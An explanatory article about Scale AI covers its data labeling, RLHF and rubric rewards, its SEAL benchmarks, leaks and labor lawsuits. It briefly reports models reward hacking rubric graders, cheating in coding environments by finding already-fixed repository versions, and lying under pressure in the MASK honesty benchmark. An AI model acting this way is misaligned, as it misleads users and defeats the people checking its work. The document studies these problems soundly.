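# Scale AI: data labeling, model evaluation and the Meta stake

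## What Scale AI sells, and how human judgments train a model

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that sells training data to artificial intelligence (AI) developers. Much of that data comes from data labeling, or annotation, in which Scale pays people to mark, write or judge examples so that a model can learn from them. The company also tests AI models through a research lab called SEAL and builds AI systems for businesses and the US military.

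Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo, who knew each other from the question-and-answer site Quora, founded Scale in 2016 through Y Combinator, a program that funds and coaches young startups. Scale fired Guo in 2018. Its early business was largely labeling images for self-driving cars. The software in these cars learns to tell cyclists from lampposts by training on pictures in which people have outlined both by hand. In 2017 Scale set up Remotasks, a platform for this work where people sign up online for small paid tasks. Many of its workers have lived in countries such as the Philippines, Kenya and Venezuela.

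Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2019 and at $7 billion in 2021. As language models spread, the work shifted from outlining objects to writing and ranking answers. Scale runs a separate platform, Outlier, for this work. Its freelancers typically have an advanced degree, professional experience or native command of a language. In August 2023 OpenAI made Scale its "preferred partner" for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, one of its language models. Scale's revenue reached $870 million in 2024, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of the company and hired Wang.

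### How labelers' rankings trained InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced several more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to correct this using the judgments of about 40 contractors, hired through Scale and the freelance marketplace Upwork. The researchers called the resulting models InstructGPT and the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

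OpenAI first collected about 13,000 prompts. Labelers wrote most of them, because few customers were yet sending GPT-3 plain instructions. For each prompt, a labeler wrote the answer a good assistant would give, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

Then the labelers turned to judging. For about 33,000 prompts they looked at between four and nine answers that models had produced and ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Its training works on pairs of answers. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, y_w the answer that the labeler preferred and y_l the one that the labeler rejected, the loss for that pair is

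loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeler would pick y_w. Suppose a labeler ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D. This gives six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. If the reward model scores A exactly 1 above B, it predicts a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 that a labeler would prefer A, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the model scores A below B by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the pairs. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed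 all the pairs from one prompt together.

The last stage needed no new labels. OpenAI took about 31,000 customer prompts, let the language model answer them, had the reward model score the answers, and used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity that PPO pushed up was the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

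π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the earlier model that had only imitated the labelers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model favors text that the earlier model would rarely have written. Without it, training can exploit the reward model's errors and produce poor answers that score well. OpenAI also mixed in some of the original next-word training, because performance on several public language tests otherwise dropped.

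Labelers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Training the large model with PPO took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

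The labelers whose judgments produced these figures had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned only the tastes of those 40 people. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a second group of labelers, who had produced none of the data and had not taken the entry test. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which makes that explanation unlikely. The check doesn't show what a wider public would have thought, because the second group came from the same vendors. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written.

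Any two labelers agreed on which of two answers was better only 72.6 percent of the time. The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers whose rankings they had trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6 percent, so they predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. Better software could not have improved these predictions much, though better or more consistent judgments might have.

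### What frontier labs buy now

InstructGPT dates from early 2022, and the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, now spend heavily on other kinds of data. A ranking records which answer a person preferred but not why. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025), a paper by Scale researchers, notes that reward models trained on preferences tend to rely too heavily on an answer's length, its formatting and the annotators' quirks, and that they need large numbers of comparisons.

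Mathematics and code allow a simpler signal. An expert writes a hard problem with a known answer or a set of software tests, and a program checks the model's attempt, giving a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Many labs use these rewards in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest of the group. PPO instead trains an extra network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs and found that PPO was generally ahead when each update used few attempts, with GRPO catching up as the number grew.

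GRPO works only with problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If every attempt has the same result, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They heard that buyers want the model to solve a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time at first, and that buyers may drop the task once the rate reaches about 70 percent. Problems therefore stop being useful quickly, and the experts have to keep writing harder ones.

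Much professional work has no answer that a program can check, but it can be graded with a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one specific prompt. Gunjal and colleagues use rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A "pitfall", a mistake that the answer should avoid, weighs 0.9.

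In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot about a fever with a stiff neck. The rubric asks whether the answer sends the person to urgent care (essential), names meningitis as a possible cause (important), explains what tests to expect (optional) and avoids advising the person to wait and see (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. A short but sound answer that only sends the person to urgent care and avoids the pitfall earns 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. A more detailed but dangerous answer that names meningitis, explains the tests and avoids the pitfall, but never mentions urgent care, earns the same score. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle, and they got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10.

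They tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Compared with a model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 scores, the rubric-trained one did up to 31 percent better, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7 percent better on a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure deserves some caution because the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the rewards in training and graded the final answers. The science test, where the gain was much smaller, did not depend on a judge model's grading in that way.

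A further experiment bears directly on Scale's business. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different sources of reward and tested the models on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Judge's 1–10 score | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
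| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a language model did as well as physicians' rubrics when the model had a good reference answer to work from. Without one, the model's rubrics had a lead of only 0.3 points over a judge that simply compared answers with the reference. The paper calls this lead significant, which seems doubtful for such a small gap. So experts may not have to write the rubrics, but someone still has to supply the knowledge behind them.

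*Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that writes rubrics and then refines them in two rounds. A model trained with these rubrics on 1,204 HealthBench prompts beat one trained with the strongest rival method at every checkpoint. The evaluation, on 500 held-out prompts, still used rubrics written by human experts. Rubrics can also help when answers can be checked. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers work in which combining answer checks with rubric scores did better than either alone, and work in which rubrics penalized faulty steps in a proof or calculation whose final answer happened to be right.

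A rubric score is a proxy for quality, even when an expert writes the rubric carefully, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. Training reinforces whatever raises the score. If the judge accepts any mention of urgent care, the model will learn to mention it, perhaps in the last line of a long, reassuring answer. This is called reward hacking, and it is also the main concern in the newest part of the market.

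Simulated workplaces, which suppliers call reinforcement learning environments, make up nearly half of Scale AI's new data training projects, according to the company. An environment is a copy of a piece of software, such as a customer database or a travel site, with known contents that engineers can reset after every run. Each task sets a goal and a starting state. The model clicks, types and uses tools while the system records each action. At the end, a verifier, which is a check designed by an expert, inspects what changed. For example, it checks whether an expense report exists and has the right total, not whether the model claims to have filed it.

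According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a faithful replica of a complex product, such as the messaging program Slack, at around $300,000. Single tasks mostly sell for between $200 and $2,000. Interviewees also described how models cheat, for instance by looking up later versions of a code repository in which somebody has already fixed the bug. A task usually goes through many revisions before its grader is safe from such tricks.

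### Bad labels and the leaks of 2025

Some bad labels come from honest disagreement between careful people. OpenAI's labelers disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. To save money, the researchers in that project sent most comparisons to only one labeler each, so they could not see which ones were in dispute. Other labels are bad because the worker lacks the knowledge for the task or clicks at random to collect the fee.

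Random clicking shrinks the score gaps that a reward model learns from the pairwise loss. If honest labelers would choose answer A over answer B 90 percent of the time, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2. If a fifth of the rankings are random, A wins only 82 percent of the recorded comparisons, and the gap falls to 1.5. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, but by a smaller margin. A bias that labelers share, such as a preference for long answers, does more harm because more data doesn't average it out. Written answers and reference solutions aren't averaged at all, so a false one becomes a training target.

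Suppliers first screen workers with an entry test. OpenAI's researchers compared candidates' rankings, and their flagging of sensitive text, with their own verdicts, looking for roughly 75 percent agreement. They also graded the answers that candidates wrote to delicate prompts, looking for roughly 6 points out of 7. Once workers are hired, more senior workers review their submissions and approve or reject them. For simulated tasks, a second annotator may also try to solve the task blind, and if they succeed, this at least proves that it has a solution. In Barber and Denain's interviews, one environment builder said that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is hard. A lab researcher wondered how to make sure that contractors were not simply using language models.

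Scale had this trouble on a large contract. In 2025 the business magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a program in which Scale's contractors, who were supposed to be specialists, helped train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents describe a flood of spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning that contractors had copied from a chatbot. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect machine-written text. Some memos told staff to shut out contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. A former Remotasks manager who reviewed and approved work told *Inc.* that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. Former contractors said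 that spammers often got paid, and that some of those Scale removed came back by disguising their internet connection.

Scale rejected the story as full of inaccuracies. A spokesperson said the documents showed that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." The two accounts are partly compatible, because the memos and the former workers describe the work Scale received, while Scale's reply is about what it sent to customers. Landymore asks whether the spam explains the errors in Google's search summaries, but offers no evidence that it does. Still, a spam filter does not verify expertise, and by the manager's account nothing else in the program did either, although Scale presented it as the work of experts.

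The other leak exposed clients' secrets. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had left dozens of project files open to anyone on Google Docs. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarizes the report: the files held private emails and confidential training material for Meta, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, and outsiders could edit some of them. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on Scale's blog, Fenkell (2026) argues that training data reflects the priorities of the labs that commission it and shows where American AI is heading, which is why Scale refuses to sell to Chinese labs. By that reasoning the leak was serious, because a rival can learn much the same things from a lab's instructions to its annotators.

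Such leaks are among the few ways outsiders learn about this work. Most contracts between data suppliers and labs are confidential, so outsiders rarely know how much Scale contributed to a given model. Barber and Denain report that labs pay four or five times as much for an environment that no competitor can buy, and that suppliers do not always know what a lab does with their product. Scale AI names Meta on its website as a customer for language-model work but does not say which data went into which model. InstructGPT's developers were unusual in naming their vendors, but they did not say how many of the 40 labelers came through Scale.

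## How Scale's research lab tests models, and what three of its benchmarks found

Scale also publishes test results for the models that its customers build. In November 2023 it founded the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) and hired Summer Yue, who had led RLHF research for Google's chatbot Bard, to run it. At the time, AI companies mostly wrote their own safety criteria, and many paid Scale to have experts apply them. Scale AI's announcement, *SEAL* (2023), argues that this was slow, duplicated work across companies, and produced inconsistent results because their guidelines differed slightly. SEAL was meant to build shared benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and to improve red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior.

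In March 2026 Scale expanded SEAL into a division called Scale Labs. According to *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026), the division covers SEAL's original subject as well as AI agents, post-training (the stage that includes RLHF), the use of AI inside companies, and work with governments. The division therefore studies both how to improve models and how to grade them.

### How the leaderboards work

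Scale opened its first public leaderboards in 2024, for coding, mathematics, Spanish and instruction following. It kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them, and promised in *Leaderboards* that such datasets "can't be gamed". Vetted annotators did most of the grading. For instruction following, they judged each response on 12 criteria and compared the models with one another, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, an outside account of the launch. Mathematics answers were graded only on whether they were correct.

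To test a closed model, Scale has to send its private questions to the developer's servers, so they do not stay entirely private. Scale therefore allows a model to appear on a board only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, the current version, repeats this rule, although its roughly 20 boards now mix private and open test sets.

A model's rank is one plus the number of models that score significantly higher. One model scores significantly higher than another if the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval is above the upper end of the other's. In November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark described below, scored 54.8 percent, and the next five scored between 46.5 and 44.3 percent. Each of these scores has a margin of error of about 2 points, so under the ranking rule all five tie for second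 place. The leaderboard instead numbers them from 2 to 6, which suggests differences that the data do not support.

Scale also runs a ranking called Showdown, which uses contributors' votes instead of fixed questions. Contributors in more than 100 countries vote on the answers they get in everyday use. They are unpaid but get free access to expensive models in return, a Scale product manager told Bloomberg (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

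### GSM1k: measuring contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data, which inflates its score. It is hard to rule out for a public test because developers train models on text from all over the internet. OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, in 2021, and by 2024 the best models solved over 95 percent of its test questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) examined how much of this was memorization by having people write a new version of the test from scratch and checking whether scores fell.

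Annotators in the United States looked at three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps. They were not allowed to use language models. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a further audit. The researchers kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because larger numbers are harder for models. Scale paid the annotators about $180,000 in total.

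Scores could fall on GSM1k simply because it is harder than GSM8k, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two tests. They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four old and one new. The participants identified the new one 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8k, did about equally well on both tests. GSM1k is thus no harder than GSM8k and may be slightly easier.

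The largest drop was 8.0 percentage points, for Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model. The strongest models of the time held up:

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change | Change with another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
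| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |

The last column comes from a second run, in which the worked examples in the prompt did not come from GSM8k. Some results changed a lot. DeepSeek-Math, which is not in the table, went from a gain of 3.1 points to a drop of 6.4. The figure for any single model is therefore less reliable than the pattern across families. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model, whatever its size, did worse on the new problems.

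To check whether the models had memorized the test, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k test questions, assuming that a model gives high probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored individual steps of a solution, and the researchers suspect that this passed on GSM8k's lines of reasoning but not the questions themselves. Developers can also overfit a test by choosing whichever version of their model scores best on it, or by buying training data that resembles it, a possibility relevant to Scale because it sells training data.

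Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them. Mistral Large's score did not drop as those of the smaller Mistral models did, which suggests that a strong enough model generalizes even if its training data contained the test. The benchmark soon became too easy. The top score on an early version of Scale's leaderboard was 96.6 percent, and Scale Labs' *Math* marks the board as deprecated from January 2025. Scale had promised to release the problems by June 2025. They are now public as Scale AI's *gsm1k* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, so they can end up in training data as GSM8k did.

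### Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025 Scale and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, released a much harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice and the rest have a short exact answer, so a language model can grade responses against an answer key. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to everyone whose question was accepted.

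Each question was first tested on the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. All of the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees, whom Scale recruited through Outlier, then scored the questions and suggested changes. In a second round, the organizers and selected reviewers chose the best questions.

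At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and o1 scored 8.0 percent, while o3-mini scored 13.4 percent on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. The organizers had removed most of the questions GPT-4o and o1 could answer, so the scores are a weaker measure of the models' knowledge than they seem. The models' confidence is more informative. Each model had to state how sure it was of its answer, and the typical gap between that confidence and its actual accuracy was over 70 points for every model.

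Selecting questions that models get wrong also selects for wrong answer keys. If a model gives the right answer but the key is wrong, the filter records a failure and lets the question through. If only 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that reached human review, or 16 percent. The reviewers would have had trouble removing them, because their instructions did not require them to verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check.

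In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, suggested that about 30 percent of the answers to the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, according to the online encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The benchmark's team reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions itself and found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The figure rose to 25 percent when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, which the team says is close to FutureHouse's method. The team estimates a disagreement rate of 15.4 percent for the whole public set.

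The dispute is largely about who should make the final decision on an answer. Phan and colleagues argue that a lone reviewer can miss a decisive source, such as a paper from decades ago, and that the question's author should be able to respond. They add that some answers rest on a contributor's own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The point about reviewers is fair, but the other two are hard to reconcile with the paper's promise that every answer is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". Even by the team's own estimate, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85 percent if the disputed keys are all wrong.

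Since then the Center for AI Safety has maintained HLE-Rolling, a version with corrections and new questions. In September 2026 it released an update that replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private reserve. On Scale's main leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.4 percent in May 2026, according to a later version of the encyclopedia article, and the top score had reached 54.8 percent by late November. The leader's calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was down to 39 points. Scale tests models on the public questions, which developers may have trained on. It keeps private questions to check for this, but Scale Labs does not report scores on them.

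### MASK: honesty apart from accuracy

A model can give a false answer because it doesn't know the right one or because its instructions make a false answer convenient. Most tests of truthfulness count both as errors, so a model that knows more will look more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), also from Scale and the Center for AI Safety, separates the two. It treats a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, and counts a lie when the model contradicts that belief under pressure. The benchmark has 1,000 public items and 500 private ones.

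Scale Labs' *MASK* uses the question of whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo as an example. With an invented pressure prompt, the test of one model would go like this:

1. The tester tells the model to act as the zoo's publicist and sell tickets. A parent asks whether the children can see a live mammoth, and the model replies that they can.
2. Separately and without any pressure, the tester asks three times whether the zoo has living mammoths. The model says no each time. It then answers two related questions, for instance whether mammoths are extinct, in a way that fits. The tester concludes that the model has a stable belief.
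3. A second language model reduces each reply to a value. The statement under pressure is "can be found" and the belief is "cannot be found".
4. A program compares the two. They differ, so the item counts as a lie. If the publicist had dodged the question, or if the answers in step 2 had been inconsistent, the item would count as an evasion.

Accuracy is a separate measure that compares the model's belief with the facts. The model in this example is accurate but dishonest, while one that said in both settings that the zoo has mammoths would be honest but inaccurate.

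Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied on 63 percent of the items, GPT-4o on 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6 percent. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The negative correlation with honesty may come partly from the scoring. The honesty score is the share of items without a lie, and a model with no stable belief about an item cannot be counted as lying on it. The paper shows that small models have fewer stable beliefs, so they can be caught lying on fewer items.

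It is also unclear whether this counts as lying. A model that plays a publicist may be following instructions, much as an actor does. The researchers later took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its statement had been true, and its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 percent of cases. This shows the model could tell the statement was false, but so could an actor. The prompts imply an intent to mislead, but the test does not check for one. The distinction hardly matters for many uses, since the parent in the example is misinformed either way.

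The automated verdicts agreed with human labels on 86.4 percent of 150 checked items, so small gaps between models mean little. The gaps on the current board are large, with honesty scores on the private items running from about 42 to 96 percent in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 percent with extended reasoning on, ahead of the larger Claude Opus 4 at 87.9, which fits the researchers' view that honesty depends more on how developers fine-tune a model than on its size. Evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses and count in a model's favor, so a score of 95 percent does not mean a model told the truth 95 percent of the time. Some evasions mislead by leaving things out, as the researchers concede in an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*.

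Scale's newer benchmarks mostly test agents, and their difficulty varies widely. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long programming tasks. The best scores that month on the three parts of SWE Atlas, which cover understanding, testing and restructuring code, were between 59 and 67 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 then led the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid remote work, with 21.3 percent.

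### The government agreement and the conflict of interest

In February 2025 Scale became an outside evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The institute and SEAL were to jointly develop tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could have Scale run these tests before releasing a model and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale presented this as a way for "independent entities" to do the technical work, saving governments the cost of building their own laboratories. Later that year the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Liu's March 2026 account of Scale Labs mentions work with governments but not the agreement, which would be odd if the program had grown large.

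Scale is independent of the government but not of the developers, because it sells them training data and one of them, Meta, owns nearly half of Scale. Scale could favor a customer by passing on test questions, choosing tests that suit the customer's model, or grading generously.

Private test sets protect against questions leaking onto the internet, but not against Scale itself, which holds the questions. The first-encounter rule would limit the advantage a developer gains from earlier tests, but Scale does not seem to apply it everywhere. For example, the MASK board ranks Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Sonnet 4 on what Scale Labs describes as a single private set of 500 items. Published methods help more, because anyone can run a model on the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam and compare the result with Scale's figure. Nobody outside Scale can check a private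 board this way, because the questions are secret.

Scale draws the people who write and review its tests from the same workforce that produces its training data, and it has a clear idea of what a good answer looks like. A customer that buys data made to similar standards may therefore do better on Scale's leaderboards without any misconduct, even if it has never seen the questions. In April 2025 Scale also released a product that finds a model's weaknesses on benchmarks and flags where more training data would help, which gives Scale a commercial interest in its test results.

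The published results do not show favoritism toward Meta. In October 2026, Meta's Muse models led at least five of the 19 leaderboards on Scale Labs' overview, and rivals' models led at least 12. In September, Claude and GPT models held the top places in Showdown, according to Scale Labs' *Research to Advance AI*. Scale has also published poor results for Meta's models. Llama 3 8B had one of the larger drops on GSM1k in 2024, the year Meta first invested in Scale, and Llama 4 Maverick still has an honesty score of just under 50 percent on the MASK leaderboard. However, Muse models hold the top three places on the leaderboards for finance, law and crisis support. They may be good at these tasks, or Meta's training data may resemble the tests, and counting first places is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

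Scale could answer part of the objection by publishing scores on the private questions of Humanity's Last Exam next to the public ones, since a large gap would expose models that had trained on the test. Only questions that Scale has never seen could rule out help from Scale itself. Its partner, the Center for AI Safety, does not sell training data, but Scale's staff helped build both joint benchmarks and Scale runs the leaderboards.

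## The people who do the labeling: pay, lawsuits and privacy complaints

Scale had about 1,200 employees in 2025, but freelancers produce most of its data. Its Outlier platform alone has more than 900,000 of them, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), an announcement by the Vienna privacy group noyb. Scale treats them as independent contractors, who generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or sick pay. The sociologist Antonio Casilli found that labelers across the industry are mostly between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education, according to AFP's summary of his research.

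### Remotasks

Scale's older platform, Remotasks, grew with the demand for driving data. Carmakers wanted labels at least 99 percent accurate, and general crowdwork sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk lost the business to specialized firms, according to an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. An investor quoted in the article defended the work by comparing work in an air-conditioned internet café with pulling a rickshaw.

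In 2019 Scale set up a company called Smart Ecosystem Philippines to run Remotasks in that country. The Washington Post found in 2023 that many of the workers were freelancers whom Philippine labor law did not cover. After Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela, competition pushed the pay for some tasks below one cent. Remotasks often paid late, and it paid some workers only a few percent of what it had promised. Low pay seems to have continued after the report. In 2025 the news site Equal Times found Philippine workers who reported earning less than the legal minimum wage for labeling data through Scale for Google's self-driving car division, according to SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies.

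Fairwork, a project at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave Remotasks one out of ten in 2022. It scores platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation, with one point in each category for meeting a basic standard and a second for meeting a more demanding one. It gives a point only when it finds enough evidence that a platform meets the standard, so a low score can partly reflect a lack of information.

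Remotasks again missed the basic standard for pay, contracts, management and representation in the 2025 report, according to *Meta's $15 Billion Scale AI Deal Could Leave Gig Workers Behind* (Perrigo, 2025). The only other category was conditions, so Remotasks can have scored two points at most. Jonas Valente, one of the Oxford researchers, acknowledged "limited efforts" at improvement but said that Scale remained far from basic standards. Scale declined to comment to Perrigo. A month earlier, it had told another outlet that it was proud of the "flexible earning opportunities" on its platforms, which does not answer the criticism about pay or contracts.

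In early 2024 Remotasks closed in several countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Scale cited administrative and operational reasons. The leaked memos from its work for Google suggest that spam may have played a part. Some of them told staff to shut out contributors from Kenya and Pakistan. The closures cut off honest workers as well as spammers.

### The lawsuits in California

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale, its top executives and the staffing firm HireArt in San Francisco in December 2024. His complaint alleges that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then reduced or refused their pay when a project ran past its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, adds allegations that software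 took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and that Scale moved people to lower-paid projects without notice.

McKinney's main claim was that Scale's contractors were really employees. California law presumes that a worker is an employee, with a right to the minimum wage, overtime, breaks and expenses. A company that says otherwise has to pass the "ABC test" by proving all of the following:

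- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: the worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Scale can argue that it meets condition A because contributors choose their own hours and can turn tasks down, though the timers and screenshots count against it. B is much harder for Scale to meet because it sells labeled data. C would also be hard to meet for most contributors, since someone like a graduate student who ranks chatbot answers in the evening does not run a labeling business. If any one of these conditions is not met, the worker is an employee.

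No court applied the test to Scale in this case. Scale disputed the claims, and the two sides settled with a retired judge as mediator. The San Francisco court has given preliminary approval to a $12.5 million fund, which covers only people who worked as Scale contributors while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. Payment depends on final approval. King & Siegel see the settlement as a sign that Scale would have struggled to pass the test. That is plausible, but the firm looks for clients among such workers, and companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. Scale can still call its workers contractors.

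In January 2025, an annotator from San Diego filed a second wage suit against Scale, accusing the company of knowingly withholding overtime pay and money owed for rest periods. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an investigation by the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, describes this case and an earlier one from October 2024, in which Scale and HireArt were accused of dismissing more than 500 workers without the legally required 60 days' notice. The San Diego plaintiff worked for Scale in 2024 and so appears to be in the group covered by the McKinney settlement.

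Other Outlier workers sued Scale in January 2025, alleging psychological harm from being assigned to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate safeguards. The case, Schuster v. Scale AI, was pending in federal court when the law firm Epstein Becker Green wrote about it. The McKinney settlement resolves separate claims about wages and hours.

The US Labor Department had also opened an investigation of Scale under President Biden, but dropped it on May 9, 2025, Gazetteer SF reports. This ended the main federal scrutiny of Scale's labor practices but did not clear the company. On the same day, Chloe Agape, a former employee in New York, filed another wage suit against Scale and HireArt and asked the court to treat it as a class action. Agape had started as a contractor in November 2023 and later held hourly and salaried jobs at Scale, so the complaints about pay extend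 beyond freelancers.

### What Outlier's workers say

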